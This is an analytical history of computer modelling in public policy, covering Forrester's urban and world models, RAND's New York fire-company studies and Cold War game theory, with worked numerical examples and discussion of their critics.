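Pentagon analysts compared bombers by what each would destroy for a given sum. A city is harder to analyse this way because its residents and businesses react to a policy for decades. By the 1960s computers were fast enough to simulate these reactions year by year. American mayors faced riots and shrinking tax revenues, and defence analysts were looking for civilian work. Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's vice president, said that cleaning up the country's cities would require the same techniques as putting a man on the Moon.

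### Stocks and flows

The most ambitious of the new models came from Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He had worked on automatic control and invented a kind of computer memory before moving to MIT's management school in 1956. There he attributed waves of hiring and layoffs in factories to managers responding too late or too strongly to changes in sales, much like the warehouse manager with month-old figures. He called his method system dynamics.

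American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) compares a system dynamics model to the plumbing of an oil refinery. The vats are stocks, such as the number of homes in a town. The pipes are flows, such as construction and demolition, and the level in one vat can open or close the valve on another. The computer repeats one calculation for every stock:

new stock = old stock + time step × (inflow − outflow)

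Suppose a town has room for 2,000 homes. Each year it demolishes 2 per cent of its homes and builds new ones equal to 8 per cent of the existing number, multiplied by the share of land still free. With 200 homes, it builds 14.4 a year and demolishes 4. With 1,000, it builds 40 and demolishes 20, so it grows faster. At 1,500, it builds 30 and demolishes 30, so growth stops. Positive feedback dominates while land is plentiful, and negative feedback takes over as the land fills up. Running the model on a computer adds no knowledge of towns, so if builders would respond to the shortage of land by putting up taller buildings, the modeller has to write that into the formula.

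According to *A Systemic Shift*, an article on Forrester's influence on urban planning, his theory assumed that complex systems with different purposes are organised on similar principles. This let him extend his method from factories to cities, and then to the whole world, in about ten years.

### Forrester's city

*Urban Dynamics* (1969) grew out of discussions with people whom John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, brought to MIT. Forrester used their knowledge, rather than statistics from any particular city, to build a model with nine main stocks: three kinds of business, three kinds of housing and three classes of people. The *Harvard Crimson* (1971) described how the model city develops over 250 years. It grows exponentially for the first century. Then the land runs out, new business falls drastically, and the city stagnates as its buildings age.

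Forrester used his model of a city to test four programmes for helping the "underemployed", his term for the poorest class: jobs, training, subsidies and low-cost housing. Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"* reports that all four made conditions worse after some short-term improvement. The simulated city revived when it demolished slum housing and put new businesses in its place. The libertarian magazine remarked that this should not surprise believers in laissez-faire. *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved* quotes Forrester's view that low-cost housing was the most damaging policy of all. In his model, it attracts more poor people than the city has jobs for and occupies land that employers could have used. He was still making the argument in 1989, in a speech on the history of his method.

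The mechanism is plausible, and planners who count only the homes they build could easily miss it. But people in the model move to and from an unlimited outside world, and its results exclude anyone who leaves the city, so a policy can seem to succeed by sending poor people elsewhere. A mayor might accept that, but a national government has to count them wherever they live. Forrester had run into the criterion problem, which neither a simulation nor a table of bombers can solve.

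His colleagues later applied the ideas in five towns, in a different way in each. In Marlborough, Massachusetts, they used no formal model, only the theory to support a verbal argument for preserving the older neighbourhoods.

### Two models of the world

In June 1970 Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials worried about global problems. He sketched a model of the world on the flight home, had a working version within weeks, and published it in *World Dynamics* (1971). The Club commissioned a team under his former student Dennis Meadows to develop the model further, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for the work. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the result to the public.

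Their model, World3, has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. It has about 150 equations, but only 12 are for stocks and 21 for flows. The rest describe influences, such as the effect of health services on life expectancy, and use more than 400 constants and starting values.

There was good evidence for some of these numbers and hardly any for others. World population was known to have risen from 1.6 billion in 1900 to about 3.5 billion in 1970, and the model reproduces this. But Meadows and colleagues had few data on how global pollution shortens lives, so they tried several possible curves. Because the choice made little difference to the overall pattern, they kept a guess in which ten times as much pollution does almost nothing and a hundred times as much does great harm.

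In the "standard run", people keep behaving as they had for the previous century, and the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. Industry grows until the best mines are exhausted. It then has to spend more and more of its capital on extracting resources, until investment can't replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output collapses, as does the modern farming that depends on it, and population falls for lack of food and health care. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources, industry grew larger and pollution caused the collapse instead. To avoid a collapse, they had to combine better technology with deliberate limits on population and industrial growth.

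The book sold about ten million copies. Nordhaus (1992), a Yale economist and one of its leading critics, attributed its popularity to worries about population and pollution and, after 1973, to soaring oil prices and slowing economic growth.

### What the critics changed

Nordhaus attacked *World Dynamics* in a 1973 article, "Measurement Without Data", and explained his objections in an interview in Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974). Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, but almost every study found the opposite. He had left out technological progress, although output per unit of input had risen by 1.5 to 3 per cent a year for a century. He had also left out prices, so nobody in his model economises on a metal when it becomes scarce. Nordhaus built a simplified version of the model and changed the assumption about population. In his version, population held steady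 or slowly declined, and people became richer than ever before.

Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had compared a single relationship in the model with data in which several other things were changing too. The chemist Ugo Bardi has also defended system dynamics against the article. Nordhaus went too far when he extended his point about population to *The Limits to Growth*, because Meadows and colleagues had assumed that rising industrial output lowers the number of children people want. But his demand that modellers check each relationship against data was reasonable, and the pollution curve would not have met it.

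A group at the University of Sussex reran the world models for its 1973 book *Models of Doom*. When they let resource supplies and pollution control improve by a per cent or two every year, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. A much simpler calculation shows why. Suppose there are 400 units of a resource, and people use one unit in the first year. If use grows by 3 per cent a year, total use after n years is

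(1.03ⁿ − 1) / 0.03

This passes 400 in the 87th year, so the stock lasts 86 full years. If technology offsets most of the growth, so that use rises by only 1 per cent a year, the stock lasts 161 years. If use shrinks by 1 per cent a year, people will never use more than 100 units in all.

| Change in use per year | Stock of 400 lasts | Stock of 800 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| +3% | 86 years | 108 years |
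| +1% | 161 years | 220 years |
| None | 400 years | 800 years |
| −1% | For ever | For ever |

Meadows and colleagues were right that finding more of a resource makes little difference while use keeps growing quickly. At 3 per cent growth, doubling the stock adds only 22 years. But they mostly modelled technological improvements as single steps. In one run, recycling and pollution control cut resource needs and pollution per unit of output to a quarter of their previous levels, starting in 1975. Growth of 3 per cent a year cancels a fourfold improvement in 47 years, whereas an improvement of 3 per cent every year would keep up with growth permanently. The two teams disagreed about the world mainly because they disagreed about whether such improvement would continue, and running their models could not settle that.

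MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, accuses the Sussex group of demanding precise data from MIT while building its own faith in technology into the equations. The accusation is partly right, because a century of progress is evidence that progress will continue for a while, but not that it will continue forever or at an affordable cost. The reruns did show that collapse was not a robust conclusion, although Meadows and colleagues had written that they did not expect further revisions to alter their broad conclusions substantially.

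### Scenarios and forecasts

Defenders of the book usually say that it offered scenarios, not forecasts. Meadows and colleagues do write that their graphs are "not exact predictions", and compare them to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will come down without knowing where it will land. Some critics also misrepresented them. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) traces the persistent claim that the book predicted resources would run out by 1990 to a hostile review from 1972. In every published scenario, the downturn comes after 2000.

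But the book also forecasts that without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century". American Scientist points out that Forrester used his results to advise Congress to curb investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Such advice depends on the model being right about what would happen without those curbs. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), a RAND paper, likewise concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated how suitable their model was as a policy tool.

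Herrington compared ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. She counted how often each scenario fitted a variable best, allowing ties:

| Scenario | Outcome in the model | Best fits |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| Business as usual, double resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Exceptional technological progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
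| Technology plus changed social priorities | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

Most of World3's values were within 20 per cent of the real ones, which is respectable for such a crude model. But this was true of all four scenarios, because they barely diverge before 2020, so we can't tell from the data whether we are heading for collapse or a gentle decline. The fit is also less impressive than it would be for a model from 1972, because the modellers had recalibrated World3 to data up to about 1990.

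Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and adjusted the model to match the data. They selected 35 parameters for possible adjustment and reduced the average error by 18 per cent. The new version still collapses from lack of resources, starting between 2024 and 2030. They held back no data to check the adjusted model against, so the closer fit does not test it. Some of the new values are strange. The share of working-age people in the labour force is 102 per cent, and the delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to 116.

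Nebel and colleagues also found that business as usual fitted slightly better than the version with double resources, whereas Herrington had found the reverse using similar data. They warn that nobody should rely on the timing of the peak, and that the model's relationships hold only until the downturn begins. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* nevertheless describes their work as a way to predict the date of collapse. The next ten years of data will be a much better test than the last fifty, because the scenarios now diverge.

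### Fire companies in New York

In 1968 Mayor John Lindsay hired RAND to help run New York, and the New York City-RAND Institute opened the following year. Its analysts worked on where to station fire companies and how many to send to each alarm, a much smaller problem than Forrester's. Fires and false alarms had risen steeply during the 1960s, and the city was short of money.

Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum found that the average distance a fire engine travels to an alarm is roughly proportional to the square root of the area divided by the number of companies free to respond. The analysts checked this with simulations and gave fire crews stopwatches to learn how travel time depended on distance. They also wrote a program for temporarily moving companies into empty firehouses during large fires. Kolesar and his colleague Warren Walker won the Lanchester Prize in operations research for this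 work on relocation.

The square-root rule can also show which companies a district would miss least. Take two invented districts, and suppose the average distance in miles is 0.6 times the square root:

| | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Area in square miles | 4 | 16 |
| Fire companies | 16 | 8 |
| Companies out on calls at a typical moment | 6 | 1 |
| Average distance to an alarm | 0.38 miles | 0.91 miles |
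| Average distance after losing two companies | 0.42 miles | 1.07 miles |

An official who wants similar response times everywhere should make the cut in the busy district, where engines would still arrive much sooner. But if the busy district has six times as many alarms, a cut there adds more to the total distance engines travel to fires. An official who wants to minimise that total should make the cut in the quiet district. RAND's analysts understood this conflict, and one of their later models had a setting for the balance between the two criteria. Both criteria are still proxies for lives and buildings saved.

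In late 1972 the city disbanded six fire companies and moved seven others, and closed many more during the fiscal crisis of the mid-1970s. Over the decade, fire and abandonment destroyed much of the South Bronx. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace argue in *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998) that the cuts fell on crowded, poor neighbourhoods and helped destroy them. Joe Flood's *The Fires* (2010) adds that the stopwatch data were poor, that the analysts paid too little attention to traffic, and that the department spared some companies in neighbourhoods with political influence.

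Defenders reply that fires were increasing long before 1972, that poverty, arson and landlords abandoning their buildings caused many of them, and that the fiscal crisis would have forced cuts anyway. All this is true, and it makes the damage very hard to estimate. The city closed fire companies in places where fires were already increasing, so comparing those places with other neighbourhoods can't easily separate the effect of the closures from the trend. The closures probably made some fires worse, but it is much less clear that RAND's formulas "burned down" the Bronx.

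The Wallaces' most interesting criticism is that the allocation models left out feedback by taking the number of fires as given. If slower responses let fires grow, then families leave, the empty buildings attract arson, and the number of fires rises. Forrester's method could represent this loop, but nobody had good measurements of its strength. RAND's models had better data but a narrower scope.

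### Lee's requiem

By 1973 American planners had spent about a decade building large computer models of land use and transport. In "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", the planner Douglass Lee listed their seven sins. The models tried to represent too much at once and serve too many purposes, but their results were too coarse for most decisions. They needed huge amounts of data, and their equations often didn't describe the behaviour their builders claimed to be modelling. They were too complicated for anyone to trace an error, and the computer's rounding and repeated calculations could introduce errors of their own. They were also very expensive. Lee advised planners to start from a particular problem, choose a method to suit it, and build only very simple models.

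Nordhaus had reached a similar view. He said that anyone who builds a model with 43 nonlinear relationships, as Forrester did, has no hope of understanding it. Their advice fits the New York record quite well, since the square-root rule was simple enough for a fire chief to dispute.

Climate models are also huge and expensive and need a lot of data, but governments rightly take them seriously. American Scientist attributes the difference to well-understood physics, decades of careful measurement, and hundreds of researchers in competing groups who check one another's work. A dozen people built World3 in a year or two, and no law of economics predicts investment as reliably as physics predicts how air responds to heat. Lee's objections therefore seem strongest against a large model whose parts nobody has tested separately. Planners kept using large transport and land-use models, with better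 data and faster computers.

### Wicked problems

Also in 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two professors at Berkeley, published "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning". They contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or winning at chess, with "wicked" ones, such as reducing crime or poverty. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because how people describe it depends on what they think would solve it. Somebody who blames street crime on too few police is trying to solve a different problem from somebody who blames it on unemployment. A wicked problem also has no point at which the work is finished, no final test of whether a solution succeeded, and no complete list of possible solutions. Each wicked problem is essentially unique, and every attempt to solve one has consequences that planners can't undo.

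If this is right, no calculation can find the correct solution to urban poverty. Forrester's recommendation to demolish slums was at best the answer to one formulation of the problem, which included the health of the city but not the people who left it.

Mathematics can still help. Rittel and Webber's main complaint about optimisation was that the wicked part comes first, when somebody decides which options to allow and how to measure success. Once people have made those decisions, a calculation can show what follows from them. New York's fire problem was wicked as a whole, since it involved housing, race and the city's finances, but the question of which empty firehouse to fill during a large fire was close to tame. The resource calculation shows that people who disagree about the future should argue about the growth of use before the size of the stock, though it can't predict whether technology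 will keep improving.

Some properties of wicked problems count in favour of models. If planners can't undo a housing project, they have a good reason to try it on a computer first. The lack of a final test is a more serious difficulty, because a bad model can stay in use for a long time, but planners can still test parts of it. RAND's analysts could time a fire engine's journey, and demographers can check whether richer families have fewer children. Rittel and Webber thought it morally objectionable to treat a wicked problem as tame. Their objection would apply to an official who presented the closure of a fire company as the output of a formula, but not to one who used the formula to find out how much longer people would have to wait for a fire engine.

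## Strategic rationality: game theory in the Cold War

RAND's analysts in New York could treat fires as random events because fires start regardless of the fire department's plans. Game theory was meant for opponents who study the other side's plans, as a bomber pilot may carefully study the enemy's air defences. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set it out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

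### Guarding two targets

Suppose a country has two targets, worth 3 and 1, and a single anti-aircraft battery that can protect either but not both. An attacker can bomb one target. The raid destroys an undefended target and fails against a defended one, so the attacker's gains are as follows:

| | Battery guards the larger | Battery guards the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the larger | 0 | 3 |
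| Attack the smaller | 1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Neither side has a good fixed plan. If the battery always guards the larger target, the attacker bombs the smaller one and gains 1. If the attacker always bombs the larger target, the battery guards it and the attacker gains nothing.

Both sides therefore do better by choosing at random. Let p be the probability that the attacker chooses the larger target. The attacker's average gain is 1 − p if the battery guards the larger target and 3p if it guards the smaller one. The worse of these two results is highest when they are equal, which happens at p = 1/4 and guarantees the attacker an average of 3/4. Now let q be the probability that the battery guards the larger target. Attacking the larger target gains 3(1 − q) on average and attacking the smaller one gains q. These are equal at q =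 3/4, which holds the attacker to an average of 3/4. The attacker mostly bombs the less valuable target, because the battery is usually at the other one.

So the attacker can guarantee at least 3/4, and the defender can guarantee to lose no more than that. In 1928 von Neumann had proved that the two guarantees always meet like this when two players with finitely many options play a zero-sum game. If V(p, q) is the attacker's average gain, this minimax theorem is

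max over p of [min over q of V(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of V(p, q)]

The number on both sides is the value of the game.

### Why minimax looked like a science of conflict

The theorem gives the defender a definite plan without having to predict the attacker. The defender could even announce the odds of three to one, as long as the attacker didn't learn where the battery was on a given day. Dalkey (1964), in *Games and Simulations*, recalls how attractive this was at RAND. Minimax was the first model that seemed suited to a contest with an opponent, and it offered a strategy both optimal and safe.

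RAND mathematicians soon worked on larger versions of the problem, as in *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value* (Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg, 1949). *Introduction to the Theory of Games* (McKinsey, 1952), a RAND textbook, applied the same theory to chess, bridge and poker as to economics, statistics and military strategy. Hopes for game theory spread beyond RAND, and according to *The Game Theory Narrative and the Myth of the National Security State* (2009), many Americans came to believe that scientists could prevent a nuclear war by treating the Cold War as a game and playing it by the right strategies.

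Dalkey writes that the early enthusiasm for game theory died down quickly, for two reasons. The first was that games with any interesting military content were too hard to compute, and those in which both sides could attack and defend looked hopeless even with the best computers. The second was that war outside tactical battles is generally not zero-sum, since both sides can lose a nuclear war disastrously. A modest set of tactical results survived, such as when to fire in a duel between missiles.

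Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist who later worked at RAND, found a weakness in the theory even for zero-sum games. *Between Worlds* (Moscati and Zappia, 2024) describes him as almost obsessed with the theory's treatment of uncertainty. In "Theory of the Reluctant Duelist" (1956), he argued that minimax suits a player who would rather not be playing and wants only to limit the damage. Suppose the defender has good evidence that the attacker goes for the larger target nine times in ten. Always guarding that target would cut the average loss to 0.1, while the minimax plan still loses 0.75. But the attacker may notice, switch to the smaller target and gain 1 every time. Minimax therefore works well against an enemy who watches and adapts but loses more than necessary against a predictable one, and the defender can't use the theorem to determine which kind of enemy he faces.

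### A hundred rounds at RAND

For games that are not zero-sum, the mathematician John Nash proposed looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. He proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, if players may choose at random. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested the idea at RAND. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, which were in cents. The players, whom Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners Dilemma* (2008) names, were Armen Alchian, the economist who criticised systems analysis, and his RAND colleague John Williams. Alchian's payoff comes first:

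| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Alchian and Williams each earn more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would earn more if both cooperated. Over 100 rounds, constant defection would give Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, while constant cooperation would give Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar.

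The mathematician Albert Tucker soon gave this kind of game its famous story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces to a talk for psychologists. In it, the police question two prisoners separately. Whatever the other does, each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, but if both confess, they serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and earned 40 cents, while Williams cooperated in 78 and earned 65 cents. These totals imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, Alchian alone defected in 18, and Williams alone defected in 8. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Williams saw early on the advantage of cooperating, while Alchian at first expected both of them to defect. Alchian later defected occasionally because Williams was earning more, and Williams, who called him "a shady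 character" in his notes, usually punished him in the next round. They both cooperated from round 83 to round 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against Nash's equilibrium. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) proposed adding a split-the-difference principle to the theory. Nash replied that the two men had played one long game, not 100 separate ones. He admitted that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect then. That makes round 99 the last one that matters, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. But Nash thought 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason this way in practice. He suggested rotating the players and hiding the results until the end, which would have tested his explanation.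 He also wrote that "one would have thought them more rational," given how much money the two men had failed to earn.

The prisoner's dilemma became much more famous than any theory of how people play it. One pair of colleagues playing for pennies couldn't settle that question. A few years later Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that recent experiments had produced little cooperation, and attributed the contradictory results to differences in technique.

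### Too many equilibria

Nash had also noticed that the argument about the last round fails if nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. The game has no fixed end, and each player counts a payoff in the next round as δ times the same payoff now. This discount factor may reflect impatience, or the chance that there will be another round. Suppose also that both players cooperate until one of them defects, then both defect for ever.

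A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5, then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

which means that δ must be at least 1/2. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate without a court or a police force, as long as each cares enough about the future.

Unfortunately for anyone who wants a prediction, the same threat can support very different arrangements. In each row below, any departure from the pattern leads to permanent defection:

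| Pattern | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| A always cooperates, B defects every second round | 1.5 | 4 | About 0.84 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, B exploits A half the time, and A accepts this because 1.5 is still better than 1. If the players are patient enough, almost any pattern that gives each of them more than 1 on average is an equilibrium. Game theorists call this the folk theorem because nobody is sure who proved it first. Sorin (2023) explains a later refinement that requires threats to be credible, meaning that carrying one out is itself an equilibrium. All three patterns meet this requirement. Under this model, the United States and the Soviet Union might cooperate, one might exploit the other, or they might stay hostile forever.

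### A game with no solution

Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined a solution differently for games with many players, who can form coalitions. Suppose three people can divide $100 by majority vote. One solution contains three divisions, in each of which two people get $50 and the third gets nothing. Under any other division, at least two people have less than $50, so those two can outvote the third and take $50 each. But no two people would both gain by moving from one of the three divisions to another. In general, a solution is a set of outcomes such that, for any outcome outside the set, some coalition can switch to one inside it that all the coalition's members prefer, and no coalition can make such a switch between two outcomes in the set.

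This game has many other solutions, which von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted and interpreted as different social conventions. They wrote that a game with no solution would force a fundamental change in the theory, but they couldn't prove that every game has one.

*The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* (Lucas, 1968) answered the question more than 20 years later by describing a ten-player game and proving that it has no solution. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* later showed that with 14 or more players, a game can lack both a solution and a core, which is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for its own members. The general theory of 1944 had failed mathematically, but this did limited damage to game theory as a whole because most of its users relied on Nash's equilibrium, which always exists. *What is a VNM stable set, really?* (Nisan, 2021) proposes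 a looser kind of solution that also always exists, in which the players can hold different beliefs.

### Schelling's theory of threats

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa reported that an early bandwagon feeling about game theory had faded. People had expected it to solve countless problems in sociology and economics within a few years, and it hadn't. The book also drew in the economist Thomas Schelling, who became game theory's most influential strategist. Zeckhauser writes in *Howard Raiffa and Our Responsibility to Rationality* that the book entranced Schelling, and that game theory had been mostly dormant until it appeared.

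In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated most conflicts as bargaining. He thought pure conflict hardly exists outside a war of extermination, because enemies nearly always share an interest in avoiding some outcomes. He therefore studied how threats and promises work, and noticed that a player can gain by giving up options.

A player can sometimes gain by giving up an option. Suppose country A's troops hold an island worth 5, with a bridge behind them. If country B attacks and A fights, both lose 10. If A retreats, B gains 5 and A gets nothing. With the bridge intact, A would rather retreat than fight, so B attacks. If A burns the bridge, B knows that an attack means a battle, so it doesn't attack and A keeps the island. Schelling also gave the example of the secret ballot. Voters can't prove how they voted, so nobody can profitably bribe or threaten them.

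This logic is sound, but it is dangerous if both sides follow it. If B has already publicly sworn to attack when it hears about the bridge, both lose 10. The model explains why committing first helps, but it doesn't predict which side will do so.

Schelling's other main idea was about how people choose among many equilibria. He asked people to imagine that they and a partner would each claim part of $100 without communicating. Each would get what they claimed only if the two claims totaled no more than $100. Any two claims that add up to exactly $100 are an equilibrium, including $99 and $1, but most people claim $50. In another question Roth quotes, three people are each given one of the letters A, B and C. They must all write the letters in the same order to win anything, and the person whose letter comes first wins the most. Most people wrote ABC, even those with the letter C, who would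 win the least from that order.

Such focal points depend on habits that the players share, and they don't appear in the table of payoffs. Schelling argued that countries at war may agree on limits in the same way, by stopping at a river or by not using nuclear weapons. The idea has lasted well, partly because he described something that the formal theory left out. He wrote that the promise of game theory in international strategy was "so far unfulfilled", and he blamed social scientists rather than the mathematics, because he thought they had been too willing to treat strategy as a branch of mathematics.

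### Moral objections

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician at the University of Michigan who ran many experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategic thinking was morally dangerous. He objected that strategists take each side's preferences as given and calculate from there, though nobody can measure the value of millions of deaths. A person with a conscience, he argued, rejects some options before calculating anything. Strategists who assume the enemy is hostile may also never discover what the two sides have in common.

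Schelling had already answered the suggestion that strategists wanted war in 1960, though not Rapoport's point about measurement. He wrote that a theory of deterrence would in effect be a theory of the skilful "nonuse" of force, and that his own theory was not about applying violence efficiently. A government that owns nuclear weapons has to decide what to do with them, even if it finds the calculations repellent.

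Dalkey's paper shows how much a model's result can depend on its assumptions about preferences. In his simplest model of a nuclear war, each side can aim at the other's weapons or at its cities and industry. Neither side can save itself by attacking weapons, so both attack cities and both perish. Dalkey then changed only the assumption about preferences, so that each side becomes steadily less willing to accept further damage as it approaches a catastrophic level. The new model had an equilibrium in which each side aimed 37.5 per cent of its forces at the other's weapons and neither suffered catastrophic damage. Dalkey conceded that his payoff function was probably a vast oversimplification of national aims and needed much more study before anyone took the analysis too seriously.

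The political scientist Philip Green made a related complaint in *Deadly Logic* (1966), that deterrence theorists were passing off political judgments as science. Their models assumed that a rational enemy would respond to threats and that threatening to kill civilians was acceptable, both of which people needed to debate. Strategists could reply that they had admitted their assumptions. Schelling wrote that the assumption of rational behaviour might give a good approximation to reality or "a caricature", and that people should use the results as a benchmark. But a benchmark is useful only if someone can compare it with what happens, and nobody could do that with nuclear war.

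RAND was also less uniform than its critics supposed. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes a fierce dispute in the early 1950s between RAND's mathematicians and social scientists over what nuclear weapons meant for war and politics. The dispute led to the first political-military games, in which people acted out a crisis instead of solving for an equilibrium.

### How much did strategists rely on it?

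In *Prisoners of Reason* (2016), S. M. Amadae makes the strongest case for game theory's influence. Amadae says that Schelling used a prisoner's dilemma in 1960 to defend mutual assured destruction, in which both superpowers hold weapons back for retaliation and so deter each other. But the prisoner's dilemma assumes that each side's first choice is supremacy. Amadae argues that once strategists accepted this assumption, it favoured a more aggressive posture of preparing to fight a nuclear war by striking the enemy's weapons.

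The assumption makes a great difference. If the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are changed so that a country that attacks alone gets 2 instead of 5, because it prefers peace to a successful first strike, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium even when the game is played only once. Neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so the danger comes from mistrust rather than greed. Anyone who chose the prisoner's dilemma as a model was therefore assuming that the Soviet Union preferred a successful first strike to peace.

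It is harder to show that this choice changed policy. Schelling wrote in 1960 that the people who devised deterrence policies had received "little or no help from an already existing body of theory". In his 1980 preface, he recalled that a journal editor had made him delete a few two-by-two tables for fear of intimidating readers. He also said he had been wrong to hope that game theory would turn towards practical problems. Dalkey reported that military applications had become rare by 1964. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Mahnken describes a gap between Cold War theories of deterrence and what American governments did.

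The Soviet Union provides another reason for doubt. It also built missiles that could destroy the other side's missiles, although *The historical contingency of rationality* (van Dongen, 2014) notes that the American idea of rationality was largely absent there as a norm. Military services have other reasons for wanting weapons that can win a war. Game theory may have given American officials a respectable argument for a posture many of them already preferred, which would be a smaller effect than the one Amadae describes.

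The economist Alexander Field drew the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing in 2014 that game theory offers little guidance about conflict. Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replies that Field attributed to von Neumann a view of the superpowers with no basis in fact, then inferred policies that don't follow from it. Zagare is right to separate the theory from von Neumann's supposed opinions. If a one-round prisoner's dilemma wrongly predicts a nuclear attack, that is evidence against using that particular game as a model.

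Game theory probably had more influence on how people thought about decisions than on war plans. Erickson and colleagues describe an ideal of rationality that was "optimizing, formal, algorithmic, and mechanical" and that spread through psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Van Dongen explains that its rules were supposed to hold for any person in any context. One of the stranger results was the work of Robert Bales at Harvard, who put three or four people in a room and had observers sort everything they did into twelve categories, such as "Shows Tension". Bales thought he had found a universal sequence of orientation, evaluation and control. The Air Force paid him to apply it at RAND to air defence, where crews had to watch the skies, identify aircraft and decide on a response. These tasks did resemble his three stages, but the stages are so general that they would also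 fit many ordinary group decisions.

Van Dongen writes that the methods' successes in telling people what to do were "extremely limited", and that historians haven't fully explained why anyone expected them to work so widely. Military funding is part of the explanation. Van Dongen also hypothesizes that the early conclusions suited powerful people. Von Neumann, a hawk, became a valued government adviser, while the physicist Niels Bohr, who argued for openness about nuclear knowledge, lost his access to politicians. Neither man could prove his case by deduction. These two careers are not enough to establish the hypothesis.

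### The disarmament contract

In the mid-1960s the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired the Princeton firm Mathematica to study the mathematics of arms control. Morgenstern and a colleague recruited a group that included Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. According to the AbeBooks description of the collected reports, the agency's problem was that neither side in a negotiation knew what an agreement would be worth to it, because neither was sure of the other's arsenal and weapons technology. From this problem Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns developed a theory of repeated games with incomplete information, in which players learn about the game from one another's moves.

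Suppose a country has two test sites, only one of which is suitable for secret weapons tests. An inspector thinks each site is equally likely to be the suitable one. Every month, the country sends a team to one site and the inspector visits one. The country gains 1 if its team is at the suitable site while the inspector is at the other. After each month's visits, the inspector learns where the team went.

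If the team always goes to the suitable site, it has an even chance of success in the first month. The inspector then knows which site to watch, and the country gains nothing more. The country does best to ignore what it knows and toss a coin every month to choose the site. The team then succeeds a quarter of the time for as long as the game lasts, which gives an average of 3 successes over a year instead of 0.5.

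In other games, the informed player does better by revealing all or part of the secret. Aumann and Maschler worked out how much that player can gain in the long run. Let p be the other side's initial probability that the first site is the suitable one, and let u(p) be the value of the game if the informed player never uses the secret. The informed player's long-run average is then the height at p of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above u. In this example u(p) = p(1 − p), which is already concave, so the informed player does best by revealing nothing. Where u lies below that curve, revealing at least some of the secret does better.

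In *Reviews and Comments*, Sorin describes further results that were less encouraging for diplomats. If both sides have secrets, an infinitely repeated game may have no value. In some cases, both sides would benefit from cooperating, but secrecy and the possibility of cheating prevent them from doing so in equilibrium. These theorems explain why disarmament is difficult, but negotiators could make little use of them, because applying them would have required a complete list of the possible arsenals, with probabilities and payoffs for each.

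The reports were very hard to obtain, and MIT Press did not publish them as a book until 1995. By then they had founded a field of research. INFORMS's *Michael B. Maschler* quotes a prize committee's judgment that the work had "profoundly influenced economic thinking". The contract therefore contributed a great deal to mathematics but did little for disarmament.

### Auctions, hospitals and animals

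Zero-sum games eventually became easier to compute. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta essentially solved a two-player form of poker, a task far beyond the computers of Dalkey's time. From 2007 the police at Los Angeles airport used a program based on game theory to randomise their checkpoints and dog patrols, a problem much like guarding two targets with one battery.

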